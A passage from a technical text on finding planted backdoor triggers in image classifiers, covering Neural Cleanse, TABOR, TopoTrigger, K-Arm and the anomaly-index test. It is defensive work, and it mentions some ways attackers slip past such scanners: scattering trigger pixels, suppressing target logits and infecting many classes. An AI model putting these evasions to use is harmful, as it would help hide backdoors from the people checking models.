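        # Pattern: gradient step using the new mask, projection
        g_d = gradient with respect to d of
              the mean of loss(f(stamp(x, m, d)), t) over x in B
        d = clip(d - mu_d * g_d, 0, 1)

        # Check the success rate and adjust the penalty
        if step is a multiple of K:
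            rate = share of X_search for which f(stamp(x, m, d)) = t

            if rate >= goal and sum(m) < run_size:
                run_size = sum(m)
                stalled = 0
                if run_size < best_size:
                    best_size = run_size
                    best = copy of (m, d)
            else if run_size < infinity:
                stalled = stalled + 1

            if rate >= goal:
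                lambda = lambda * 1.5
            else:
                lambda = lambda / 1.5

            if stalled = P:
                leave the inner loop

if best = none:
    return "no trigger found at the required success rate"

(m, d) = best
check_rate = share of X_check for which f(stamp(x, m, d)) = t
return m, d, best_size, check_rate
```

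## Keeping the recovered trigger small and in one place

A search can return a trigger that works on 99% of images and still looks nothing like a patch. The only penalty on its shape so far is the L1 norm of the mask, which would stay the same if the mask values were shuffled across the image. The classification loss alone therefore determines where the changed pixels lie. A classifier uses evidence from the whole image, so the most useful pixels are often far apart.

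Although the penalty removes pixels that contribute too little, it also leaves many faint values behind. Where the search comes to rest, every mask value strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_{i,j}} = -\lambda$$

so strengthening the mask there would lower the classification loss by exactly as much as it raised the penalty. A pixel whose first slight change helps a lot, and whose further change helps little, settles at a low value. When hundreds of pixels behave like this, the mask becomes a thin haze over the picture.

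In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues ran the *Neural Cleanse* search ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 model, looking for a trigger that would make the model classify planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1, which leaves at least 90% of the original pixel in place. The *Neural Cleanse* trigger changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images, while the trigger found by their own method changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

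Deleting the faint values afterwards often breaks the trigger. When Tao and colleagues trimmed the *Neural Cleanse* triggers to the size of their own across all class pairs of the CIFAR-10 model, the average success rate fell from 65.5% to 39.8%, compared with 78.2% for their own triggers. On photographs of house numbers, the same trimming lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, because a few strong pixels are enough to turn one digit into another.

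The problem also occurs in backdoored models. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10 the *Neural Cleanse* search with a poorly chosen $\lambda$ can return a widely spread mask unrelated to the planted trigger.

### Removing the mask

Tao and colleagues blame the problem on multiplying the mask by the pattern. A pixel's colour cannot change where the mask is zero, and it changes slowly where the mask is faint. At a mask value of 0.05, only a twentieth of the gradient reaches the colour. While the colour is poor, raising the mask value does little to reduce the loss. The search can then settle on many partly useful pixels when a few well-coloured ones would work better. The researchers plotted the loss along two random directions and found several dips for *Neural Cleanse* and a smooth valley for their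 own method. The plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the trigger sizes are better evidence than the plot.

Their method has no mask. Each colour value gets two unbounded variables, $b^+$ for brightening and $b^-$ for darkening:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\big(x + 255\,h(b^+) - 255\,h(b^-)\big), \qquad h(b)=\tfrac12\big(\tanh b+1\big)$$

The function $h$ rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. The search minimises the cross-entropy plus a weight $\alpha$ times

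$$\sum_{i,j}\Big[\max_c\, h\big(b^+_{i,j,c}/10\big) + \max_c\, h\big(b^-_{i,j,c}/10\big)\Big]$$

and adjusts $\alpha$ according to the success rate. Taking the maximum over the three colour channels means that a pixel pays only for its most-changed channel in each direction.

Dividing by 10 gives even faint changes a large penalty. At $b^+=-3$ the pixel brightens by 0.25% of its range, less than one brightness level, yet the penalty is 0.35. At $b^+=3$ it brightens by 99.75% and the penalty is 0.65. The penalty for a nearly full change is therefore less than twice the penalty for an invisible one, whereas under an L1 penalty on a mask it would be about 400 times as large. This brings the total penalty closer to a count of changed pixels, known as the L0 norm, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the method as an approximation of that norm.

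A single tanh running from −1 to 1 could both brighten and darken a pixel, but "no change" would then lie at the steepest point of the curve, where the search can hardly settle. Using one function for brightening and another for darkening gives each a flat stretch at zero. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, supports this reasoning. Over ten runs on the plane-to-dog task, the full method changed 39 pixels on average, while using one variable for both directions changed all 1,024. The average was 85 pixels when only brightening was allowed and 46 without the tanh penalty, so most of the reduction comes from separating the two directions.

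The gap is wider on ImageNet, where an image has about 50,000 pixels. For eight class pairs of a clean model, *Neural Cleanse* changed more than 25,000 pixels per trigger and succeeded on 42% of new images on average. Tao and colleagues' method changed between 432 and 822 pixels, succeeded on 62%, and took about four minutes per trigger, compared with nine for *Neural Cleanse*. Tao and colleagues also adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which deletes the least important pixels after each round and cannot restore them. It took more than 14 hours per trigger and succeeded on at most 4% of new images.

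For clean models, Tao and colleagues replaced $h$ in the image formula with a clipped straight line, which was faster. They needed the tanh version for planted triggers. On two backdoored models from IARPA's TrojAI competition, it reduced the recovered trigger from 381 pixels to 86 and from 616 to 351. Detection improved much less. Substituting the new search into K-Arm, a scanner already close to 90% accurate, raised its accuracy by at most two percentage points on 300 models. Smaller triggers help detection only if the trigger recovered for the infected class shrinks more than those for the other classes.

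The method also does nothing to place its 39 pixels next to one another. Its penalty is still a sum over separate pixels.

### Penalties that compare neighbours

Total variation adds up the differences between adjacent mask values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m)=\sum_{i,j}\big|m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1}\big|+\sum_{i,j}\big|m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j}\big|$$

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring mask values. For a solid mask of zeros and ones, this sum is the length of the mask's outline. Some methods square each difference instead. The table compares five masks with the same L1 norm. The isolated pixels touch neither each other nor the edge of the image.

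| Mask | L1 norm | Total variation | Squared differences | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 square, away from the edge | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| The same square in a corner | 16 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Straight line of 16 pixels, away from the edge | 16 | 34 | 34 | 1 |
| 16 isolated pixels | 16 | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 160 isolated pixels with mask value 0.1 | 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 160 |

Total variation penalizes the scattered pixels four times as much as the square. The squared version does so only for solid masks. Squaring shrinks small differences, so the faint haze in the last row gets a lower penalty than the solid square. A defender who uses squared differences therefore needs some other protection against faint masks. Both versions halve the penalty for a square in the corner, because the two sides on the image border have no neighbours to differ from. Padding the mask with zeros on all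 sides removes this advantage.

If total variation has weight $\beta$, switching on an isolated pixel adds $4\beta$ to the objective, on top of the $\lambda$ that each pixel adds. Extending a straight edge by one pixel adds $2\beta$, filling a right-angled notch adds no $\beta$ term, and closing a one-pixel hole subtracts $4\beta$. The search therefore tends to grow an existing patch instead of starting a new one. For the same reason, it fills gaps that are part of the attacker's design and rounds off corners. If $\beta$ is too large, the working trigger with the lowest objective may include useless pixels between two useful ones.

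*NeuronInspect* (2019) looks for backdoors in heatmaps of the pixels that drive each class score. It uses a related measure, the L1 norm of the Laplacian, a filter that compares each value with those around it. For a mask, with the usual four-neighbour filter, this norm is 32 for the square away from the edge and 128 for the 16 isolated pixels, the same ratio as total variation. A steady fade from 0 to 1 adds to total variation at every step, but adds to the Laplacian norm only where the slope changes.

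### Four faults and TABOR's terms for them

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, chose their penalties by looking at failed reconstructions. They trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier and ran the mask search on both. Some of the resulting triggers were far too large and some were scattered. Others were compact but covered the sign itself, and some overlapped the planted trigger but extended beyond it. They added four terms to the objective:

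$$\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(d') \\
R_2 &= \lambda_3\, s(m) + \lambda_4\, s(d') \\
R_3 &= \lambda_5\, \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x),\, y\big) \\
R_4 &= \lambda_6\, \ell\big(f(m\,d),\, t\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $y$ is the image's true class, $E$ is the elastic net (the L1 norm plus the L2 norm), $s$ is the sum of squared differences between neighbours, and $d'=(1-m)\,d$ is the part of the pattern that the mask hides.

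$R_1$ is meant to prevent oversized triggers. Its second half also discourages haze by penalising the part of the pattern that the mask hides. This part is large where a bright pattern value lies under a faint mask, and the search can reduce it by making the mask solid or the colour dark. $R_2$ penalises scattered masks.

$R_3$ blacks out the masked region and requires the model to classify the object correctly from what remains, which rules out a patch over the middle of a stop sign but allows one in the corner. $R_4$ places the trigger alone on a black background and requires the model to classify it as the target class. This is meant to keep only the pixels responsible for the misclassification, but a trigger with surplus pixels can also pass, so removing them still depends on $R_1$.

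The defender has six weights to set. Guo and colleagues start them all low and then raise or lower them by a common factor according to the success rate, as with $\lambda$ in the basic search. This schedule doesn't change the ratios between the weights, so the defender still has to choose those ratios. The best starting value of $\lambda_1$ was a thousand times larger for ImageNet than for traffic signs. On one traffic-sign model, Guo and colleagues tried every combination of two starting values per weight and saw almost no effect on detection.

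To test whether the shapes improved, Guo and colleagues compared recovered masks with planted ones. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies inside the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. For a white 8 by 8 square in the bottom right corner of traffic-sign images, *Neural Cleanse* scored 0.58 on both, while their method scored 0.95 on precision and 0.98 on recall. Their method also had a higher F1 score, which combines the two measures, than *Neural Cleanse* on 18 of 20 backdoored traffic-sign models.

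Recovering the trigger was harder on ImageNet. For a Firefox logo of 100 by 100 pixels in the bottom left corner, TABOR's mask had a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.09, meaning it was in the right place but covered less than a tenth of the logo. Guo and colleagues did not switch the four terms off one at a time, so their experiments don't show how much the smoothness penalty contributed compared with the others.

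The method assumes that the trigger has a simple shape and sits in a corner. Guo and colleagues justify this by noting that a patch in the middle may hide the object and attract a person's attention. No term in the formulas refers to corners, but $R_3$ penalises masks over the object, and the squared differences give masks at the image border a lower penalty. Xiang and colleagues object that real triggers can lie elsewhere, such as glasses on a face or a sticker on a stop sign.

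### Counting connected pieces

*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces a penalty that discourages fragmented triggers without restricting their size or shape. The number of connected pieces is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so the method, TopoTrigger, replaces it with a smooth quantity from persistent homology, which tracks which features of a shape survive as a threshold changes.

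Treat the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value, and imagine it under water. As the water level falls from 1 to 0, each peak emerges as an island. When the water reaches the highest pass between two islands, they join, and the one with the lower peak ceases to count as a separate piece. The level at which an island emerges is its birth, and the level at which it joins a higher one is its death. The penalty adds up the squared differences for all islands except the most persistent one, $p^*$:

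$$L_{\text{topo}}(m)=\sum_{p\neq p^*}\big(\text{birth}(p)-\text{death}(p)\big)^2$$

Suppose a mask has a main peak of 0.9 and a second peak of 0.6, with a pass of 0.2 between them. The second peak contributes $(0.6-0.2)^2=0.16$. The gradient is 0.8 at the second peak and −0.8 at the pass, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the peak to 0.52 and raises the pass to 0.28, which reduces the contribution to about 0.06. With further steps, the second piece either disappears or merges with the first. The classification loss influences which happens.

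The penalty is 0 for the 4 by 4 square in the table above and 15 for the 16 isolated pixels. It is also 0 for the line of 16 pixels, and even for a thin connected path winding across the entire image, because a connected shape need not be compact. Hu and colleagues therefore add a regulariser that sums the mean mask value and the standard deviations of the mask's horizontal and vertical positions. The two deviations add up to 2.2 pixels for the square and 4.6 pixels for the line.

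Their search has no fixed target class. It only lowers the probability of the image's true class, so it may end in a class that has nothing to do with the backdoor. To improve the odds, they run it three times per image and add a diversity term in round $i$:

$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{j<i}\big\|m\,d-m_j\,d_j\big\|_2$$

This rewards distance from the triggers $m_j d_j$ found in earlier rounds. Adding bright pixels is one way to increase that distance, so the reward can also favor larger triggers, which conflicts with the size penalty. A defender who searches each class pair separately has already fixed the target and needs this reward less.

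Hu and colleagues tested both terms on 1,008 models from the fourth round of the TrojAI competition. They fed measurements of the recovered triggers, such as size, spread and number of pieces, to a small network trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both terms, three candidates | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| Both terms, two candidates | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Without the topological term | 0.89 ± 0.04 |
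| One candidate, so no diversity term | 0.85 ± 0.02 |

The topological term's gain of 0.03 is smaller than the variation between test splits. But the term helped by 0.03 to 0.06 at all six training-set sizes tested, from 25 to 800 models, so chance is a less likely explanation. It also shortened the search from about 50 iterations to about 30, though each iteration has to recompute the landscape's peaks and passes. Changing the term's weight had little effect on the result.

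Most of TopoTrigger's lead over other methods comes from the trained detector. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with an outlier test like the one in *Neural Cleanse*, the AUC fell to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for *Neural Cleanse* itself. The version with the trained detector reached 0.89 even without the topological term. In the same comparison, TABOR scored 0.71 in the first round of the competition and 0.52 in the fourth, where each trigger worked on a single source class and could depend on further conditions.

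### Fixing the shape in advance

A defender can also avoid the penalty by restricting the mask to one small region. Xiang and colleagues use a solid square of fixed width and optimise only the pattern inside it. For images 32 pixels wide and squares 15% to 20% as wide, this means searching each class pair twice, once with a square 5 pixels wide and once with a square 6 pixels wide. Because the size is fixed, the defender measures the share of images that change class instead. In a backdoored pair, a small square can change the class of most images.

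They put the square in an arbitrary position and keep it there. This works if the attacker varied the trigger's position during training, because the model responds to the trigger wherever it appears. Xiang and colleagues found that when every poisoned image had the trigger in the same place, shifting it by one row or column severely weakened the attack. In that case, a square in the wrong place could fail to reveal the backdoor, and a 6 by 6 square has 729 possible positions in a 32 by 32 image.

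To let gradient steps move the box, the defender can soften its edges:

$$m_{i,j}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-|i-u|}{\tau}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-|j-v|}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The centre $(u,v)$ and half-width $r$ replace 1,024 separate mask values, and $\tau$ sets the softness of the edges. A convex polygon works the same way, with one factor for each side. The mask is always one compact piece and needs no smoothness weight. However, the gradient for the position comes almost entirely from pixels near the edges of the box. When the box is far from the trigger, the gradient provides little information about which way to move it, so the search needs many starting positions.

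### The bias towards expected shapes

Each of these constraints changes what counts as a small trigger. Under any measure of size, the planted trigger is still an upper limit on the smallest trigger for its target class, but it may not be as much smaller than the changes that clean classes need. If the total-variation weight is half the L1 weight, the 4 by 4 square scores 16 + 8 = 24 and the 16 isolated pixels score 16 + 32 = 48. An attacker can therefore double the trigger's measured size by scattering its pixels, which makes it harder to tell from an ordinary change.

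Strong locality penalties can also erase a useful difference between clean and backdoored models by forcing the triggers recovered from both into compact patches. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) reconstructed triggers for encoders, networks that turn images into lists of features for other models to use. The planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The triggers recovered from backdoored encoders clustered towards that corner, while those from clean encoders were spread over nearly the whole image.

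Some recent detectors don't require the trigger to be local. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which scans models that match images with text, uses no mask or smoothness term and lets every pixel change by at most 4/255 of its range. This suits a faint trigger across the whole image but rules out a solid patch. Assuming a local trigger can also fail. In a test in *GARD* (2026), a defence that searches for a local patch identified the wrong target class when the trigger covered the whole image.

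A defender who does not know the trigger's shape can run the search twice from the same random values, first with the L1 penalty alone and then with a locality term added. If the trigger becomes compact and keeps its success rate on held-out images, the locality term has not weakened it. If the success rate collapses, it depended on the scattered pixels, and the defender should keep both results.

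## Searching every pair of source and target class

The search described so far starts from a given source class and target class, but a defender scanning an unknown model knows neither. For a model with $K$ classes, a target-wise scan runs $K$ searches, one for each target class, each using pooled images from all the other classes. A pair-wise scan runs $K(K-1)$ searches, one for each ordered pair of classes. The order matters because a trigger that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs usually doesn't have the reverse effect.

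### How pooling hides a backdoor

A source-agnostic backdoor responds to the trigger in images of any class, while a source-specific one responds only in images from classes the attacker chose. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), most defences are ineffective against source-specific backdoors.

A target-wise scan can miss a trigger that works on only one source class. In a ten-class model, if the pool has equal numbers of images from the nine non-target classes, such a trigger flips one image in nine, or 11%. To reach a 99% success rate, the search must also flip images from the other eight classes, for which there is no shortcut, so the resulting mask is about as large as for a clean class. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) gives essentially the same explanation for why *Neural Cleanse* is ineffective against source-specific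 triggers.

Wang and colleagues expected this problem when they designed *Neural Cleanse*, and proposed searching each pair separately. In one small test, they planted a backdoor for a single pair of digits in an MNIST model, which has only ten easily distinguished classes, and the pair-wise version detected it.

Xiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained 25 CIFAR-10 models for each of three kinds of backdoor, then compared four settings of the *Neural Cleanse* search with five variants of their own pairwise scan.

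| Planted backdoor | Detected by target-wise scan | Detected by pair-wise scan |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 36–56% | 92–100% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 16–64% | 92% |
| Faint chessboard, nine source classes | 88–100% | 100% |

The two scans also use different kinds of trigger, a mask and an additive change, so the columns don't isolate the effect of pooling. The last two rows are more informative because the chessboard is equally faint in both. The target-wise scan usually finds the backdoor when it works on nine source classes but often misses it when it works on one. Lowering the required success rate from 80% to 50% did not help with either single-source backdoor.

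Xiang and colleagues also judged the pair-wise scan more strictly, counting a detection only if it identified both the right source class and the right target class. Some of its misses came from what they call collateral damage. A backdoor trained only on cars often also works on other classes, especially those that resemble cars, so the scan can find an equally small trigger for a source class the attacker never chose. When they required only the right target class, the pair-wise scan detected all 25 single-source chessboard backdoors.

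An attacker can reduce collateral damage by adding training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. This makes the backdoor harder to find with pooled images, but should make the true pair stand out more in a pair-wise scan. A pair-wise scan also provides many more ordinary trigger sizes for the later anomaly test. In a ten-class model with one target, it provides at least 81, compared with nine from a target-wise scan.

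### What a full scan costs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes.

| Classes | Target-wise searches | Pair-wise searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

The last row is for the face-recognition model that Wang and colleagues searched using one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Their search took an average of 14.6 seconds per target class, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching every pair would take about 278 days. This extrapolation assumes that a search over one source class takes as long as a search over 1,282 of them.

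Xiang and colleagues argue that the two scans should in theory cost the same. Suppose each step uses $N$ images per source class and each search takes $T$ steps. A target-wise search processes $(K-1)N$ images per step, and there are $K$ such searches. A pair-wise search processes only $N$ images per step, but there are $K(K-1)$ searches. Both scans therefore process

$$K(K-1)\,N\,T$$

images. On ten-class models, the pair-wise scan was actually faster, at 698 seconds compared with 912 for *Neural Cleanse*, because moving nine classes at once takes more steps than moving one.

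The argument depends on the pooled search using images from every class at every step. With 1,283 classes and 25 images from each, each step would use 32,050 images. A defender would draw a small random batch instead, and a pooled step would then take no more compute than a pair-wise one. So a pair-wise scan takes little or no extra time for ten classes, but could take up to about a thousand times as long as a pooled scan for a thousand classes.

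Every search is independent, so a defender can divide the work among many graphics cards. Newer hardware alone has not eliminated long scan times. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a target-wise *Neural Cleanse* scan takes 383 seconds for ten CIFAR-10 classes, 4,383 seconds for 43 traffic-sign classes and more than 24 hours for 200 classes of larger photographs. The time per class rises from 38 seconds for CIFAR-10 to 102 seconds for traffic signs, even though the images are the same size and the networks are of the same six types. Part of the increase may come from the difficulty of moving images from more classes to the target at once, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

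### Stopping most searches early

Wang and colleagues reduced the computing time by running every search briefly and finishing only the promising ones. After each iteration on the face-recognition model, they listed the 100 classes with the smallest masks. They stopped this first pass once consecutive lists had shared more than 50 classes for ten iterations in a row. The first pass took 35 minutes.

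They then ran the full search on those 100 classes and on another 100 chosen at random. They needed the random group because the anomaly test compares each trigger with ordinary ones, and the 100 smallest triggers are not a fair sample. The second pass took 44 minutes, bringing the total to 1.3 hours, compared with 5.2 for the full scan. The short scan still found the infected class, with almost the same anomaly index as the full scan (3.92 against 3.91), and wrongly flagged nine classes instead of 23.

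Early stopping shortens each search but does not reduce the number of searches. At the same speed, the first pass over all pairs of the face-recognition model would take about 31 days. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation for searching pairs from a factor of $K$ to a factor of $\log K$, but they do not describe or test one. Repeatedly halving the set of source classes would have the same problem as pooling, because the first half would contain 641 classes, of which at most one might respond to the trigger.

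Early stopping also fails if the true target's trigger shrinks slowly at first. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, give the example of a 14-class model from the TrojAI competition with a source-agnostic backdoor. To meet the ten-minute time limit, they kept only the five classes with the smallest triggers after ten steps. The true target's trigger was still larger than most of the others at that point, so the scan discarded the target class.

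### Choosing the next search with K-Arm

Shen and colleagues' method, K-Arm, avoids making one early, final selection. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one.

In K-Arm, each possible search is an "arm". There are $K$ target-wise arms and $K(K-1)$ pair-wise arms, or $K^2$ in total. One round on an arm continues its search until it finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them. The scan proceeds as follows:

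1. Run two rounds on every arm as a warm-up.
2. With probability 0.3, choose an arm at random. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest score.
3. Run one round on that arm and update its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a trigger is small enough or the time runs out.

The score of arm $a$ rewards both rapid shrinking and small size:

$$A(a)=\frac{\|M_1(a)\|_1-\|M(a)\|_1}{\text{time spent on } a}+\frac{\beta}{\|M(a)\|_1}$$

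Here $M_1(a)$ is the first mask that worked, $M(a)$ is the current one, and $\beta$ is 100,000. Shen and colleagues print the first difference with the opposite sign, but that would penalise triggers that shrink quickly and contradict their description.

Suppose one arm's mask has shrunk from 1,200 to 1,000 in ten seconds, and another's from 4,000 to 2,000 in the same time. The first arm scores 20 + 100 = 120 and the second 200 + 50 = 250. K-Arm therefore continues with the second arm, although its trigger is twice as large. As progress slows, the size term matters more.

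This helped with TrojAI model #18, whose target class had a very large trigger after the first round. That trigger remained larger than many of the others until round five, then became clearly the smallest. A single early selection would have discarded the target class. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of four competition datasets, the true target had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of models after the warm-up and in about 90% by the end. The early figure somewhat overstates the risk of preselection, because a shortlist would still include a target ranked second or third.

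In about 10% of models, the true target never reached first place. Choosing arms at random does little to fix this when there are many of them. With 506 pairs from a 23-class model and 200 choices after the warm-up, a given pair has only about an 11% chance of being chosen at random at least once. With 20 arms, the chance is 95%. The warm-up also takes a lot of computation, because it runs on every arm. K-Arm therefore works best when another method has already shortened the list of arms.

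### Screening pairs before any search

Shen and colleagues shorten the list of class pairs by running clean images through the model and looking at the logits. Poisoned training images still show objects from their original classes, so the model can learn to associate ordinary features of the source class with the target class. This association raises the target's logit even when the trigger is absent.

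A pair passes the screen if the target's logit is in the top 25% of all class logits for at least 90% of the source-class images. A target-wise arm passes if the same is true for at least 65% of the images from all classes. The screen needs no gradient steps, and on ImageNet models it reduced 1,000 target-wise arms to about 20.

The table shows results for models from the second TrojAI dataset, which contains both source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors.

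| Method | Accuracy | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | Not reported | Over 30,000 s |
| *Neural Cleanse* with early selection | 51% | 3,708 s |
| K-Arm | 76% | 1,957 s |
| K-Arm with screening | 75% | 141 s |
| K-Arm with screening and reverse search | 89% | 341 s |

After K-Arm's own selection, screening provides most of the remaining time savings and barely reduces accuracy. The reverse search also looks for a trigger from the target class back to the source, to rule out pairs of classes that only look alike. It roughly doubles the time but produces the largest further gain in accuracy.

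Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduces scanning time by 62–99% compared with *Neural Cleanse* and ABS, a scanner that starts from suspicious neurons. The reduction depends strongly on the number of classes. In Shen and colleagues' own figures for the five-class models of the first TrojAI dataset, K-Arm takes 276 seconds and *Neural Cleanse* takes 624, a reduction of only 56%.

The gains were largest on ImageNet. On six models with source-specific backdoors and seven clean ones, *Neural Cleanse* had not finished a pair-wise scan after a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. K-Arm with screening and reverse search took about 4,000 seconds per model and classified all 13 correctly. ABS also classified all 13 correctly but took 389,000 seconds.

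If the screen removes the true pair, however, no later step can recover it. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model to keep the target's logit low on clean images. On ten CIFAR-10 models, a moderate version of this attack reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one reduced it to 40%. The attacks also lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 71% and 66%, respectively, which a user might notice. A defender with more time can loosen the screen's thresholds and list the pairs it removed, so that a clean result doesn't appear to cover them.

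### Models with many classes since 2025

Recent methods have made target-wise scans faster but provide little new evidence on source-specific backdoors. *CLIP-Inspector* runs about 32 projected gradient steps for each candidate class and scans 50 classes in under an hour on an Nvidia A100. The adapted *Neural Cleanse* search takes six hours and Tao and colleagues' method takes eight, but both make five passes through the images while *CLIP-Inspector* makes one, which probably explains much of the difference.

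The 50 candidates always included the true target, even for datasets with many more classes. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to scan every class, which could take up to 20 hours for 1,000 classes at the same speed. CLIP-Inspector also pools unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes, so it cannot search by source class. *InverTune* (2025), which repairs models that match images with text, first identifies the likely target, using all 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates.

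*Isolate Trigger* (2025) avoids going through the classes. It first screens the samples, which takes 0.14 seconds per sample on MNIST and 0.53 seconds on a face-recognition dataset, compared with 2.32 and 250 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*. Samples that look suspicious go on to a slower analysis, which takes 541 seconds each on the face dataset, so the total time saved depends on how few samples the screening flags.

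Yu and colleagues' own detector checks only the final layer for a class whose weights or bias differ from the rest. It takes about a millisecond, regardless of the number of classes. On 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.2% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean models. The defender first has to calibrate it on other models known to be clean or backdoored. It identifies a suspected target class but does not reconstruct a trigger.

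A defender could use that target to narrow a pair-wise search from 39,800 pairs to 199 in a 200-class model. Yu and colleagues did not test this combination. The main attacks in their benchmark either send all classes to one target or shift every class to a neighbouring one, so it is unclear how often the detector would identify the target of a backdoor limited to a single pair.

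## Deciding whether a recovered trigger is anomalous

A scan returns a trigger for nearly every class or class pair it searches, even if the model is clean. No trigger size is suspicious in itself, because a fixed cut-off that suits one dataset can fail on another. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, found that masks were generally larger for images of 96 by 96 pixels than for images of 32 by 32, in both infected and clean classes. Evidence of a backdoor therefore has to come from comparing a model's triggers with one another, or from some property other than size.

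### The anomaly index

Wang, Yao and colleagues compare the L1 norms of the masks with their median. They take the distance of each size from the median, and the median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. If $s_t$ is the mask size for target class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$A_t=\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant lets the index be read in standard deviations. Half the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation. A class counts as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The mask must be smaller because an unusually large one only means that it is hard to make the model assign other images to that class.

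Suppose a scan of ten classes returns masks of size 12, 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 95. The median is 79, the MAD is 9, and the scaled MAD is 13.3. The smallest mask lies 67 below the median and has an index of 5.0. The next smallest lies 17 below and has an index of 1.3, so only one class crosses the threshold.

The ordinary standard deviation would work less well here, because the outlier inflates it. The mask of size 12 raises the standard deviation to 23.8 and pulls the mean down to 73.4, so it lies only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. In a set of ten values, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

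Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the index on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They had planted four of the backdoors themselves, and the other two were in face-recognition models that other researchers had attacked by a different method. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In four of the backdoored models, the index flagged only the infected class. It also flagged 23 uninfected classes in the 1,283-class model trained on the YouTube Face dataset, and one in a model that the other researchers had attacked.

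According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. At best, this holds for a single class considered alone. If the mask sizes of clean classes were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling below the cut-off. The chance of at least one false flag would then be about 21% in a clean model with ten classes and 63% in one with 43. Xiang and colleagues measured similar rates for ten classes when they ran four settings of *Neural Cleanse* on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, wrongly flagging 4% to 28% of the models depending on the setting.

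In the infected YouTube Face model, 23 of the 1,282 uninfected classes crossed the threshold. By the same arithmetic, about 29 should cross it by chance, but no class did in the clean version of that model, which shows that real mask sizes do not follow a normal distribution closely. Wang, Yao and colleagues regard the extra flags as useful warnings, since those classes are easier to reach than the others.

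### When many classes are infected

The median and the MAD tolerate several outliers, but only while most classes are clean. Suppose the attacker in the example above infects more classes, so that masks of size 13, 14, 15 and 16 replace the smallest clean masks one at a time. The index of the smallest mask is 4.3 with three infected classes and 3.2 with four. With five, it drops to 0.7 because the median lies halfway between the infected and clean groups, far from every mask.

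Real models reach the limit sooner because their clean classes vary more. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted triggers for several target classes in the same model, with a separate trigger for each class. On German traffic signs, detection became very difficult once they had infected more than 8 of the 43 classes. They could detect up to 3 infected classes of 10 for digits, 24 of 65 for one face dataset and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

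The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, and in the traffic-sign model every infected class had a smaller mask than any uninfected class. A person looking at the sorted sizes could therefore see two groups even though the index flags no outlier. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the triggers by hand.

*UMD* (2023) automates the search for such a group. It measures transferability between class pairs, clusters the pairs to select a suspicious set, and then tests the set's trigger sizes together. This allows any number of source classes, each with its own target. Its detection accuracy was higher than earlier detectors' by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on German traffic signs and 8% on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

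### A test that allows for the number of pairs

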